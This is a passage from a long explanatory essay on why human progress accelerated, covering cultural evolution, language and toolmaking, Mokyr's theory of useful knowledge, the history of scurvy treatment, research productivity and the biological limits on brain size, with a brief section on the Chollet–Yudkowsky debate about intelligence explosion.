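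Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person. In simulations where everyone copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, larger populations were no more skilled than smaller ones. They add that a group could make up for losing its best teachers by practising more.

Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had already covered a mixture of the two kinds of learning. If a share *p* of learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents, the change per generation is *p* times as large as if everyone copied the expert, but the critical population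 stays the same.

That equation assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying the expert, progress would depend mostly on the people who copied the expert, and a population in which half did so might need to be up to twice as large. Henrich's conclusion would still hold, because there would still be a critical population size. For now, though, Tasmania is weak evidence for the model. Henrich and colleagues do not defend the Tasmanian case in their reply, but set it aside for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it.

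Comparisons between living societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, both of food-producing societies, linked larger populations to more complex culture. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does.

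Henrich and colleagues answer that the theory depends on how many people share information, not on census population, because foragers who visit and trade with their neighbours can learn from many people outside their own group. The objection is fair, but it leaves the theory hard to test on real societies until someone measures those connections. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, and Henrich and colleagues cite several in which the size and connectedness of groups affected how much skill they built up. These experiments support the mechanism but can't show how much it mattered in prehistory.

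If the mechanism did matter, it might help explain why the second jump came so late. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) models a world in which skills support larger populations and larger populations sustain more skills. This world has two stable states, one with few people and little culture and one with many people and a lot of culture. People could stay in the first for a very long time even though they were capable of the second. In the model, modern humans always pass through a narrow corridor of land, but their advanced culture sometimes does not spread with them. The effect of population on culture is an assumption of the model, so the results are not evidence for it.

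### What language adds

In Henrich's model, more accurate copying greatly reduces the number of learners needed to maintain a skill. If teaching lowers *α* from 8 to 7, that number falls from 1,670 to 620. Language is the obvious way to make copying more accurate, since a teacher who can talk can explain what a learner has missed.

*The origins of language in teaching* argues that language began as a way of passing on such skills. It starts from the fact that children have to learn a language, whereas most primate calls are inborn. Learned signals make sense if the things worth communicating about change too fast for genes to keep up. The climate changes too slowly to explain this, and it would have affected other primates in the same way. Tools and ways of finding food are better candidates, because our ancestors kept changing them.

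In 2015, Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested how much teaching and speech help people learn to make Oldowan flakes, the simple tools that hominins made for more than a million years. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* describes the five conditions:

| Condition | Help the learner received |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | None; the learner worked alone |
| Emulation | Learning from a toolmaker who did not teach |
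| Basic teaching | Simple visual communication |
| Gesture | Teaching with gestures |
| Full language | Teaching with gestures and speech |

Each condition had six to eight trials. Learners did better as the help increased, but the last step, from gesture to full language, did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The experiment is therefore better evidence for teaching than for speech. Morgan and colleagues suggest that toolmaking changed so little for so long partly because early hominins lacked good ways of passing it on.

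Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech among 30 novices working on pieces of the same shape and size. They too conclude that toolmaking had a part in the origin of language. Their conclusion fits brain-scan studies that Key cites, in which making hand-axes activated regions strongly linked to language, although the overlap does not show which ability came first.

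The people in these experiments had grown up with language, so they may have used words to think even when nobody was allowed to speak. They were also learning a skill that a teacher can show. Speech should help much more with things that are out of sight, such as where a herd was last week or why a root is poisonous unless soaked. An experiment on flaking stone probably misses much of what language added, and it provides no estimate of how much that was.

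### Perreault's estimate of what culture achieved

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), the anthropologist Charles Perreault tried to measure how much farther people spread with culture than they would have through genes alone. He collected maps of where nearly 6,000 species of land mammal live and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet*, he then worked out how a group's range tends to increase with its age, its number of species and the variety of its members' body sizes. He used these relationships to estimate how much evolution a typical group of mammals would need to cover as much land as humans do.

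Spreading across as much land as humans have is estimated to take genetic evolution about 88 million years and 2,200 species. Humans did it as a single species in about 300,000 years, roughly 300 times as fast. The grey wolf has the next-largest range, covering half as much land, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Humans spread so widely partly because different groups specialised. Inuit hunters and Kalahari foragers, for example, might not last long in each other's homes.

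The figure of 300 depends on the starting date. It falls to about 15 if we count from the split from chimpanzees six million years ago, on the grounds that the abilities behind culture took that long to evolve. It rises to more than 1,200 if we count from 70,000 years ago, when the human niche in Africa began to widen. With any of these starting dates, humans spread much faster than mammals usually do.

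The estimate is less informative about the cause. Mesoudi, who was not involved in the study, thinks culture was probably a key to human success but told Scientific American that the explanation could instead be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture of these. Perreault compared humans with other mammals, and humans differ from them in all these ways, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. A species that could reinvent warm clothing in every generation would also spread without waiting for its genes to change.

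There is separate evidence that culture changes quickly. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared changes in tools with changes in animals' bodies. Technology changed faster, even after the study allowed for how quickly each species breeds and for the length of time measured, since both kinds of change look faster over short periods. This helps explain how people could go from farming to spaceflight in about 400 generations, but not why they started when they did.

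### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet applied a similar view of human success to AI. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argued that most of our intelligence is outside our brains, "externalized as our civilization". He meant language, books, mathematical notation, computers and other people, which help individuals solve problems they could not solve alone. Chollet concluded that because progress comes from civilisation as a whole, a single AI system cleverer than a person would not suddenly leave everyone else behind.

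Yudkowsky replied later that year that civilisation cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees don't become scientists when they live among people. He had also written that autumn about AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind had trained to play the board game Go without showing it any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It played better without the knowledge that people had built up over centuries. But Go has exact rules, so a program can try out millions of moves in simulation, whereas much of the knowledge in medicine or metallurgy came from slow experiments on real patients and metals.

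Brains and civilisation multiply each other's effects, so they don't contribute separate shares, as Chollet's word "most" suggests they do. A person without any culture and a chimpanzee surrounded by it would both achieve very little. The important question for AI is how much more a better mind could achieve with the same libraries as everyone else. Chollet's argument doesn't show that this gain is small, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that it stays large above the human level. The comparison shows only that a mind needs some minimum ability to benefit from a library.

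## The case that better methods of reasoning set the pace

Books can preserve mistakes as well as discoveries. In Henrich's model, learners copy whoever makes the best fishing nets. That works because anyone can see whose net catches more fish, but it is much harder to see which doctor has the better theory of fever. Doctors had large brains, language and books, yet for centuries they bled patients who would have done better without it. Some philosophers and economic historians therefore think that progress became fast when people got better at finding and correcting false beliefs.

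In this explanation, "epistemology" means methods for telling true beliefs from false ones, such as controlled experiments, exact measurement and open criticism. The word usually means the philosophical study of knowledge.

Better methods of reasoning are offered as an explanation for the second jump, mainly its last few centuries. Large brains and language existed long before then, so neither can be what changed. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) reports that incomes in Britain and Sweden rose and fell from the early 14th century to the start of the 18th with almost no lasting growth, although the period included the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Over the past 200 years, income per person in both countries has grown by about 1.5 percent a year, which doubles it every 47 years.

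### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves, including why things work. A biologist has this kind when she knows that yeast gives off gas. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do things, as in a recipe, a technical drawing, or a baker's habit of leaving dough in a warm place.

Before 1750, people made things well without knowing why their methods worked. Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth*, calls this a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Trial and error could produce great inventions, such as the printing press and the three-masted ship in the 15th century, but few improvements followed. Mokyr thinks progress on the steam engines and cotton machinery of the late 18th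 century could also have stalled. They kept improving because people increasingly understood them. Someone who knows why a device works can repair it, adapt it to new uses and avoid experiments that are bound to fail.

Each kind of knowledge also helps the other grow. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) traces one such loop from Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643, through Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump, to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Help went the other way in 1830, when Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens that removed the blur and false colours of earlier ones. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly.

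Understanding why a discovery works can also make it easier to accept. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found in the 19th century that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he couldn't explain why. The Nobel Prize account suggests that his advice might have caught on sooner if he could have shown that handwashing kills dangerous bacteria.

Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Press release*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of creative destruction, the process in which new products drive out old ones. In their 1992 model, companies do research to patent better products, which earn them monopoly profits until a rival invents something better. More research by everyone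 shortens each company's time in the lead, so each has less reason to invest. The rate of growth depends on the balance between this effect and the incentive from monopoly profits.

Their half of the prize is about why anyone pays for research, not how to reason well. The committee also credited Mokyr with showing that growth needs skilled artisans who can turn designs into products, and a society that lets new technology displace old interests. The award therefore supports better reasoning as one of several conditions for lasting growth. As part of his evidence, Mokyr notes that nearly all the countries that were rich and industrial by 1914 had taken part in the Enlightenment, the 18th-century movement based on faith in reason and useful knowledge, though he accepts that this correlation does not prove cause.

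### How many trials a theory saves

A hypothetical example, not taken from Mokyr, illustrates his point about avoiding hopeless experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate substances cures a disease, and each trial tests one substance. Without a theory, finding the cure takes 500.5 trials on average. A correct theory that rules out all but 20 substances cuts the average to 10.5.

A theory saves much more time when several choices have to be right together. A recipe with six steps and ten options at each step has a million versions. If a theory rules out all but three options at each step, 729 versions remain. At one trial a day, the average search falls from about 1,370 years to one year.

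Theories can be wrong, however. Let *q* be the chance that the substances a theory keeps include the cure. Suppose that people test those first and, if they all fail, go back to the rest. With *n* substances, of which the theory keeps *m*, the average number of trials is

*(m + 1)/2 + (1 − q)·n/2*

For 1,000 substances and a theory that keeps 20, this gives:

| Chance that the theory keeps the cure (*q*) | Average trials if people go back | Chance of never finding it if they don't |
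|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5 | 0% |
| 90% | 60.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 260.5 | 50% |
| 0% | 510.5 | 100% |

Even people with a completely wrong theory need only ten more trials than people with no theory, provided that they abandon it when it fails. If they hold on to it, they never find the cure. Abandoning a theory looks easy in this calculation because every trial gives a clear answer. But real patients recover or die for many reasons, so a doctor can usually find an excuse for a favourite theory.

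### Deutsch and Strevens on giving up wrong theories

The physicist David Deutsch thinks progress depends on criticism. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still explain the facts. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. The myth would have explained winter just as well with a different god and a different grievance. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because its details all matter, and it implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Deutsch thinks people were always able to create such explanations, but that most societies suppressed criticism to keep their traditions unchanged.

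The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) that modern science began when its members adopted a narrower rule, which was to settle their disputes only by empirical evidence. A scientist may privately believe a theory because it is beautiful or suits a religion, but may not argue for it on those grounds in a journal. Since only evidence counts, scientists put enormous effort into small, tedious measurements. For example, two rival laboratories spent years processing huge numbers of sheep and pig brains to find the structure of one hormone.

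Deutsch and Strevens disagree about what counts as a good reason to reject a theory. Deutsch thinks people should reject most theories without testing them, because they are bad explanations, and that experiments are mainly useful for choosing between good ones. Under Strevens's rule, a scientist cannot win a public dispute by pointing out that a rival's theory is a bad explanation. Deutsch also thinks the same habit of criticism brings progress in politics and morals, whereas Strevens's rule applies only to science. Strevens calls the rule irrational because following it means ignoring considerations that may be relevant, and he thinks this is why nobody adopted it for so long.

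Both accounts fit the late timing of the second jump, and both rely on historical cases their authors chose. The history of scurvy is a useful check, because doctors had a cure, lost it and had to find it again.

### How doctors found, lost and recovered the cure for scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It makes gums swell, teeth loosen and old wounds ache, and it eventually kills, but fresh food containing the vitamin cures it quickly. Sailors discovered the value of citrus fruit many times. *Scurvy*, a German medical history, quotes a military doctor who in 1735 advised ships with scurvy on board to sail to Portugal for orange juice.

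In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. According to the Linda Hall Library, the remedies were cider, vinegar, dilute sulphuric acid, sea water, barley water, and oranges and lemons. The pair who got the fruit recovered within days. The James Lind Library points out that Lind gave no reason for choosing these six remedies and had no theory of the disease behind the trial. He later recommended juice he had concentrated by heating, which destroys its vitamin C, and he never tested the concentrate.

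The Royal Navy took until 1799 to order lemon juice for all its ships on foreign service. As a result, scurvy admissions at one naval hospital fell from 1,457 in 1780 to only two in the five years from 1806 to 1810, according to the blog Idle Words (2010). Nobody knew what in the juice worked against scurvy, though many people credited the acid.

That mistake became dangerous in 1860, when the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the effect of fresh lemon juice, although limes are more acidic and by that reasoning should have worked better. The navy's juice had also stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, which destroyed more of the vitamin. Few people noticed, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then in 1875 a British expedition to the Arctic came down with scurvy, including men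 who had taken their lime juice every day.

Doctors now had evidence that citrus did not work. They also knew that Arctic explorers who ate fresh bear or walrus meat stayed healthy without fruit or vegetables. Researchers had recently found that bacteria caused several diseases, so some doctors proposed that scurvy was slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat. This theory explained why fresh meat was safe and seemed to explain why lime juice had failed.

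Supporters of the poison theory also did experiments. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an unsigned medical article, describes a test on three groups of monkeys by the explorer Frederick Jackson and the doctor Vaughan Harley. Monkeys that ate meat from a freshly opened tin stayed well. Those that ate meat from a tin opened some days earlier developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the stale meat plus an apple or a banana every day, and also became ill, but less severely. The article called the results strong support for the theory, but said that a few dozen experiments could not settle the matter. Yet if the cause were a shortage of something in fresh food, the monkeys that got fruit would be expected to be less ill, as they were.

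The theory then guided Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which set out in 1901. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how the Royal Society and the Royal Geographical Society set up a hygiene committee, whose members tasted possible provisions and asked for an analyst to test them. In Antarctica, doctors inspected every tin as it was opened. The crew got scurvy anyway. Fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured them, but Scott concluded that the poison must be too faint to taste. For the next long journey he replaced preserved meat with seal, and had it boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. As Idle Words explains, the boiling removed its vitamin C, and all three men on that journey developed scurvy.

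In Norway in 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying beriberi, another disease of poor diet, and wanted to use a mammal instead of pigeons. By luck they chose guinea pigs, which are among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C. On a diet of grain, the guinea pigs developed a disease very like scurvy. Researchers could now test one food after another on animals, and they soon showed that scurvy was caused by a deficiency. In 1932 Albert Szent-Györgyi identified the missing substance.

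The search calculation fits this history well. Lind had no theory and got lucky with a short list of remedies. People who believed the poison theory then looked for untainted meat. When careful inspection of the tins failed, Scott gave up preserved meat instead of reconsidering whether the food lacked something, which the theory had ruled out.

Deutsch's test would have counted against the poison theory from the start, because its supporters kept varying it, saying that darkness, cold, hard work and idleness could all make people more vulnerable. But the correct theory would also have looked contrived in 1900, since it required an unknown substance that was present in fresh limes and bear kidneys but missing from lime juice that had passed through a copper pipe. Strevens's rule fits the recovery better, because an experiment ended the dispute. Yet supporters of the poison theory also appealed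 to experiments, so agreeing to argue only from evidence was not enough to protect them from error. Nobody had a test that could distinguish the two theories until the guinea pigs fell ill.

### Crafts that improved without science

Many techniques have improved without any theory behind them. The people of Tierra del Fuego developed an arrow that took 14 steps to make, with no science of flight, and British watchmaking, as Mokyr notes in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, improved steadily without major inventions. The economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda used the values of stolen watches in London court records to estimate that the real price of watches fell by about 1.3 percent a year between 1685 and 1810, which is close to the rate at which British incomes grew after industrialisation.

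Even when science was available, it did not always help. In 1786, three leading French scientists established the chemical nature of steel, but the historian John Harris found that only people who already knew how to make steel could understand their paper. Harris even thought that French steelmakers suffered from listening to scientists. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, agrees that many important advances early in the Industrial Revolution owed little directly to science.

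Mokyr replies that useful knowledge includes much more than scientific theory. Henry Beighton published a table in 1718 showing how large a steam engine's cylinder had to be to raise a given amount of water. Engineers relied on such tables for more than a century before anyone worked out the laws of thermodynamics. People in the 18th century also measured and catalogued soils, metals and fuels that they could not yet explain. Mokyr counts all of this as propositional knowledge and argues that without new knowledge of this kind, craft improvement would eventually have stopped.

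This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, because almost any successful craft keeps some record of what works. Watchmaking also relied on science, since good pocket watches depended on the balance spring, which the physicist Christiaan Huygens introduced in 1675. We can't observe whether improvement would have run out without science. Europe's earlier inventions did stall, which is some evidence that it would have, but watches show that a craft could improve for a very long time first.

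### Why more researchers have not meant faster growth

If better methods set the pace, one might expect progress to keep speeding up as methods improve. Recent figures don't show this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide economic growth into two parts:

*growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers*

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier working paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort across the US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth in economic productivity has therefore dropped by a factor of about 1.8. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund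 later applied the same method outside the US and found a similar decline.

Part of this fall comes from the choice of unit. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling is a vastly bigger task than the first. If we count transistors added instead, each researcher achieves far more than before. But incomes also grow by percentages, so the percentage measure is still the right one for asking whether research can sustain economic growth.

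Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count ideas more directly. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research has risen, while the part of firms' growth that patenting does not account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, discussing an earlier version of the work, reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, counting as breakthroughs those patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article attributes the decline in growth to markets in which the most productive firms no longer win customers from weaker ones.

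Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms can file more of them without inventing more. The average patent's stock market value has also fallen. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good ideas less, but the value would also fall if the ideas had become smaller. The dispute is still open, although the patent data make it harder to assume that slower growth means poorer research.

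Even if research productivity has fallen as far as Bloom and colleagues estimate, methods need not have become worse, because researchers solve the easy problems first and leave the harder ones. Pessimists such as the economist Robert Gordon conclude that people have already picked most of the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr answers that science builds "taller and taller ladders" to reach the higher fruit, and lists better microscopes, lasers, gene editing and now AI among the new research tools. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run their ability has usually grown faster than the difficulty.

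The figures cannot separate these effects, because research productivity depends on the quality of methods relative to the difficulty of the problems. A 41-fold fall in productivity since the 1930s could mean that methods haven't improved and problems have become 41 times harder, or that methods have become ten times better and problems 410 times harder. Either way, growth speeds up only when better methods and more researchers together outpace the rising difficulty, which hasn't happened in the United States since the 1930s.

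## Why brains did not grow sooner or larger

If thinking is as useful as Yudkowsky believes, it is odd that so few animals have large brains. Even human ancestors kept ape-sized brains for about two-thirds of the time since the split from chimpanzees. One possible reason is that more thinking would have helped, but the animals could not grow or feed the larger brains it required, or give birth to young that had them. Another is that more thinking would have led to few extra descendants, even without these limits.

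The reason brains did not grow sooner or larger affects what we can infer about AI from the human record. If the obstacles were biological, such as surviving famine or fitting through the birth canal, we can infer little from them about how much better a larger artificial mind would think, because it would not face them. It would be a worse sign for AI if larger brains had brought little benefit, unless that was only because animals such as squirrels have limited uses for thinking.

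### What a brain costs to run

An adult's brain uses 20 percent of the body's energy but makes up only about 2 percent of its weight. A child's brain uses a far larger share. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. The brain's share of the body's resting energy is between 52 and 60 percent at birth and peaks at about 66 percent in childhood, when the brain uses about 43 percent of all the energy a child needs in a day. Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains need the most energy, and grow faster as that need falls. The researchers conclude that slow growth helps children meet their brains' energy needs.

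Ape brains use much less energy than human brains. *The atlas of StW 573*, a study of an australopith skeleton from South Africa, estimates that the brain takes 27 percent of resting energy in humans, 9.7 percent in chimpanzees and 6 to 7.5 percent in the australopith. Its figures for total resting energy imply that a human brain uses about 420 kcal a day and a chimpanzee's about 130. Our ancestors therefore had to get roughly 290 kcal more from food each day, or use that much less elsewhere in the body.

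In *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, Aiello and Wheeler (1995) proposed that humans could fuel a larger brain because they had a smaller gut. Large-brained mammals did not seem to have faster metabolisms than others, so some other organ had to be using less energy. The liver and gut use as much energy for their weight as the brain does, and the human gut is much smaller than expected for a primate of our size. A smaller gut needs food that is easier to digest, such as meat. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello later called the change of diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth that need not have been a "prime mover". Better food may have made larger brains possible without making greater intelligence more useful.

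The hypothesis failed a broad test. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared brains and organs in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller guts, as the hypothesis predicts they should. *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011) describes the typical trade-off in mammals as one between the brain and fat reserves. An animal can survive a lean season by living off its fat or by using its intelligence to find food, and most species rely on one or the other. Humans rely on both, with large brains and more body fat than any other ape.

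The premise that humans and chimpanzees have the same metabolic rate has also weakened. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* still reported it as fact when the test came out. Later measurements of people and zoo apes showed that, after allowing for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. Much of the difference is energy the body uses at rest. The difference is larger than the extra 290 kcal the brain needs, but it also has to cover having children more often than apes do. Humans seem to have met most of this extra demand by taking in more energy, not by using less on their guts.

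Navarrete's co-authors still think a smaller gut might help explain the difference between humans and great apes. *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (Isler and van Schaik, 2014) mentions an experiment in which guppies bred for larger brains ended up with smaller guts and fewer young. This is direct evidence that brains can compete with digestion and reproduction for energy, though a result from a few generations of guppies may not hold for apes over a million years.

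### Which animals can afford one

Isler and van Schaik argue that almost any animal would benefit from being cleverer, so differences in brain size should mostly reflect differences in the ability to support a large brain. They tested this by predicting primate brain sizes, allowing for body size. Lifespan and a stable diet through the year accounted for about half of the variation. Adding newborn size raised this to 79 percent, while adding group size and help with raising young raised it only to 82.5 percent.

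Isler and van Schaik admit that most of their measures can be read either way. A long life may allow a large brain to evolve, or a large brain may help an animal live longer. Likewise, a monkey may eat well all year because it is clever. The evidence for energy limits on brain size is therefore less decisive than it first seems, even though the social uses of intelligence explain so little more.

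*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) reports a larger comparison, covering all the main groups of animals with backbones. For a given body size, brains are larger in species with large newborns and in species with warm bodies. The comparison used 2,580 species for newborn size and 1,059 for temperature. Even birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains than fish with more complicated ones, which is hard to explain if the usefulness of thinking determines brain size.

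Newborn size matters because a young animal has to fuel its brain before that brain is any good at finding food. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that parents solve this problem by feeding their young for longer. That limit is clearly about energy. Temperature is harder to classify, because a warm body both reduces the brain's share of the energy and helps the brain work better. Song and colleagues point out that changes in body temperature make a brain work worse.

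Slow reproduction can also limit brain size in large, safe animals. A mother with large-brained young reproduces slowly, and in mammals a longer life does not fully make up for this. Beyond a certain brain size, a population recovers so slowly from a drought or an epidemic that it is likely to die out. Isler and van Schaik call this limit the "gray ceiling" and tentatively put it at 600 to 700 ml for apes. They think our ancestors exceeded it when fathers, grandmothers and others began to help feed mothers and children.

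The timing is about right. Cut marks on animal bones suggest that hominins were getting meat from large animals by 2.5 million years ago, and by 1.8 million years ago they walked efficiently and probably hunted or scavenged in groups. Brains began their first long period of growth about 2.0 million years ago. But fossils of early *Homo* from between 2.5 and 2.0 million years ago are too scarce to establish which of these changes came first.

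### Dying before learning pays

A large brain also needs time to fill, and for a small animal time is dangerous. Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put numbers on this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Suppose that half of a species dies every three months. The share still alive after *t* months is

*2^(−t/3)*

If half of the surviving animals die every three months, 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, live to 30 months. A species that extended its learning from three months to 30 would therefore have 1/512 as many survivors to use what they had learned, and each would need to leave 512 times as many descendants to make up for the loss.

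The same calculation gives very different results for safer animals. The 18-year column uses the age at which hunter-gatherer men start to produce more food than they eat.

| Time in which half die | Alive at 30 months | Alive at 18 years | Gain each survivor needs to justify learning for 30 months instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1% | practically none | 512 times |
| 1 year | 18% | 0.0004% | 4.8 times |
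| 5 years | 71% | 8% | 1.4 times |
| 20 years | 92% | 54% | 1.1 times |

The table assumes a constant death rate that learning does not lower. Real parents protect their young, and a clever animal may avoid some predators, but no plausible amount of cleverness would make up for a factor of 512. Isler and van Schaik make a similar argument from real animals. Tree squirrels and ground squirrels have different brain sizes, and they differ mainly in how likely a predator is to eat them.

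This argument is mostly about the drawbacks of larger brains and longer childhoods. Thirty months of learning might greatly improve a mouse's life, but almost no mouse would live long enough to benefit. Shulman thinks hominins escaped this limit because they were already large and long-lived, and because language and tools then gave them more to learn in each year of childhood. Fire and hunting helped provide the energy for larger brains. Each change made still larger brains and longer childhoods worthwhile, much as in the loop that Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated.

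Shulman says other species did not start on this path because a trait has to help right away to spread, even if a different one would lead to language in a million years. On this account, more intelligence would have brought whales and other primates little benefit. Whales have large brains but no hands, which rules out many ways of using intelligence. Other primates have hands and sometimes discover a useful trick, such as opening clams with a rock, but they do not teach it and easily lose it.

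### Does the birth canal set the limit?

A brain does most of its growing after birth, so a species could evolve larger adult brains without larger newborns by letting the brain grow for longer. This matters because, as Patel remarked to Shulman, a baby with a brain twice as large would probably kill its mother. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that children's brains reach at least 90 percent of adult size at five to seven years in older studies, and peak at about 12 in newer brain scans.

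That would mean more years of feeding a dependent child, so avoiding one burden increases another. It might not fully work either, since Song and colleagues found that mammals with larger newborns tend to have larger brains as adults. Some researchers doubt that the pelvis determines a newborn's size at all. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that a pregnancy ends when the mother can no longer meet the fetus's growing demand for energy. If they are right, difficult births are still dangerous, but the mother's energy supply limits the size of a baby's head before the pelvis does.

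### Counting neurons

Brain size would be a poor guide to intelligence if some brains have many more neurons than others of the same weight. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons by dissolving brains into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Shulman summarised her findings in an online discussion with Yudkowsky. Brain weight rises with the number of neurons, *n*, as *n*^1.6 in rodents but only as *n*^1.1 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain is about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex, the folded outer layer, as a capybara's 76-gram brain.

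The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and about ten times as many as a rodent brain of that size would have. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel argues that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so the human brain's seemingly high 20 percent share of the body's energy is no more than its number of neurons requires.

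These counts help explain why rodents never evolved a brain like ours, because a rodent brain with as many neurons would be enormous. They also suggest that the main saving in space came early, when the first primates evolved a compact way of packing neurons, and that hominins mostly added more neurons packed the same way. Shulman thinks a larger brain and a longer childhood could explain much of what makes humans different, just as AI models improve with size and training.

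Neuron counts leave out where the neurons are and how they connect. An elephant's brain weighs about 2.5 times as much as ours and has three times as many neurons, but 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and may be so large because of the trunk. The elephant's cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours. A neuron's location also affects how much energy it uses. According to *From fossils to mind*, about 80 percent of human neurons are in the cerebellum and use around 10 percent of the brain's energy, while the 20 percent in the cortex use nearly 60 percent. By those figures, a neuron in the cortex uses about 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, so any fixed figure for energy per neuron can only be an average over the whole brain.

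Energy use also does not seem to fully explain why elephants did not become as intelligent as humans. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and because energy use rises roughly as the 3/4 power of weight, it has about 16 times as much energy available and could easily supply a human brain. Shulman guesses that intelligence is four to ten times less useful to an animal without hands, but that would not fully offset the elephant's energy advantage. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of ours but a third of the neurons, so each extra neuron takes about six times as much tissue, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Shulman told Yudkowsky that he did not find his own explanations fully satisfying.

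There is also evidence that the brain's wiring changed. Humans have a gene called SRGAP2C that other apes lack. In 2012, Cécile Charrier and colleagues made mouse neurons produce the gene's protein, and the neurons formed more connections, which took longer to mature. A slow-maturing brain could have more time to learn from experience, but a result in mice cannot show how much the gene affected human thinking.

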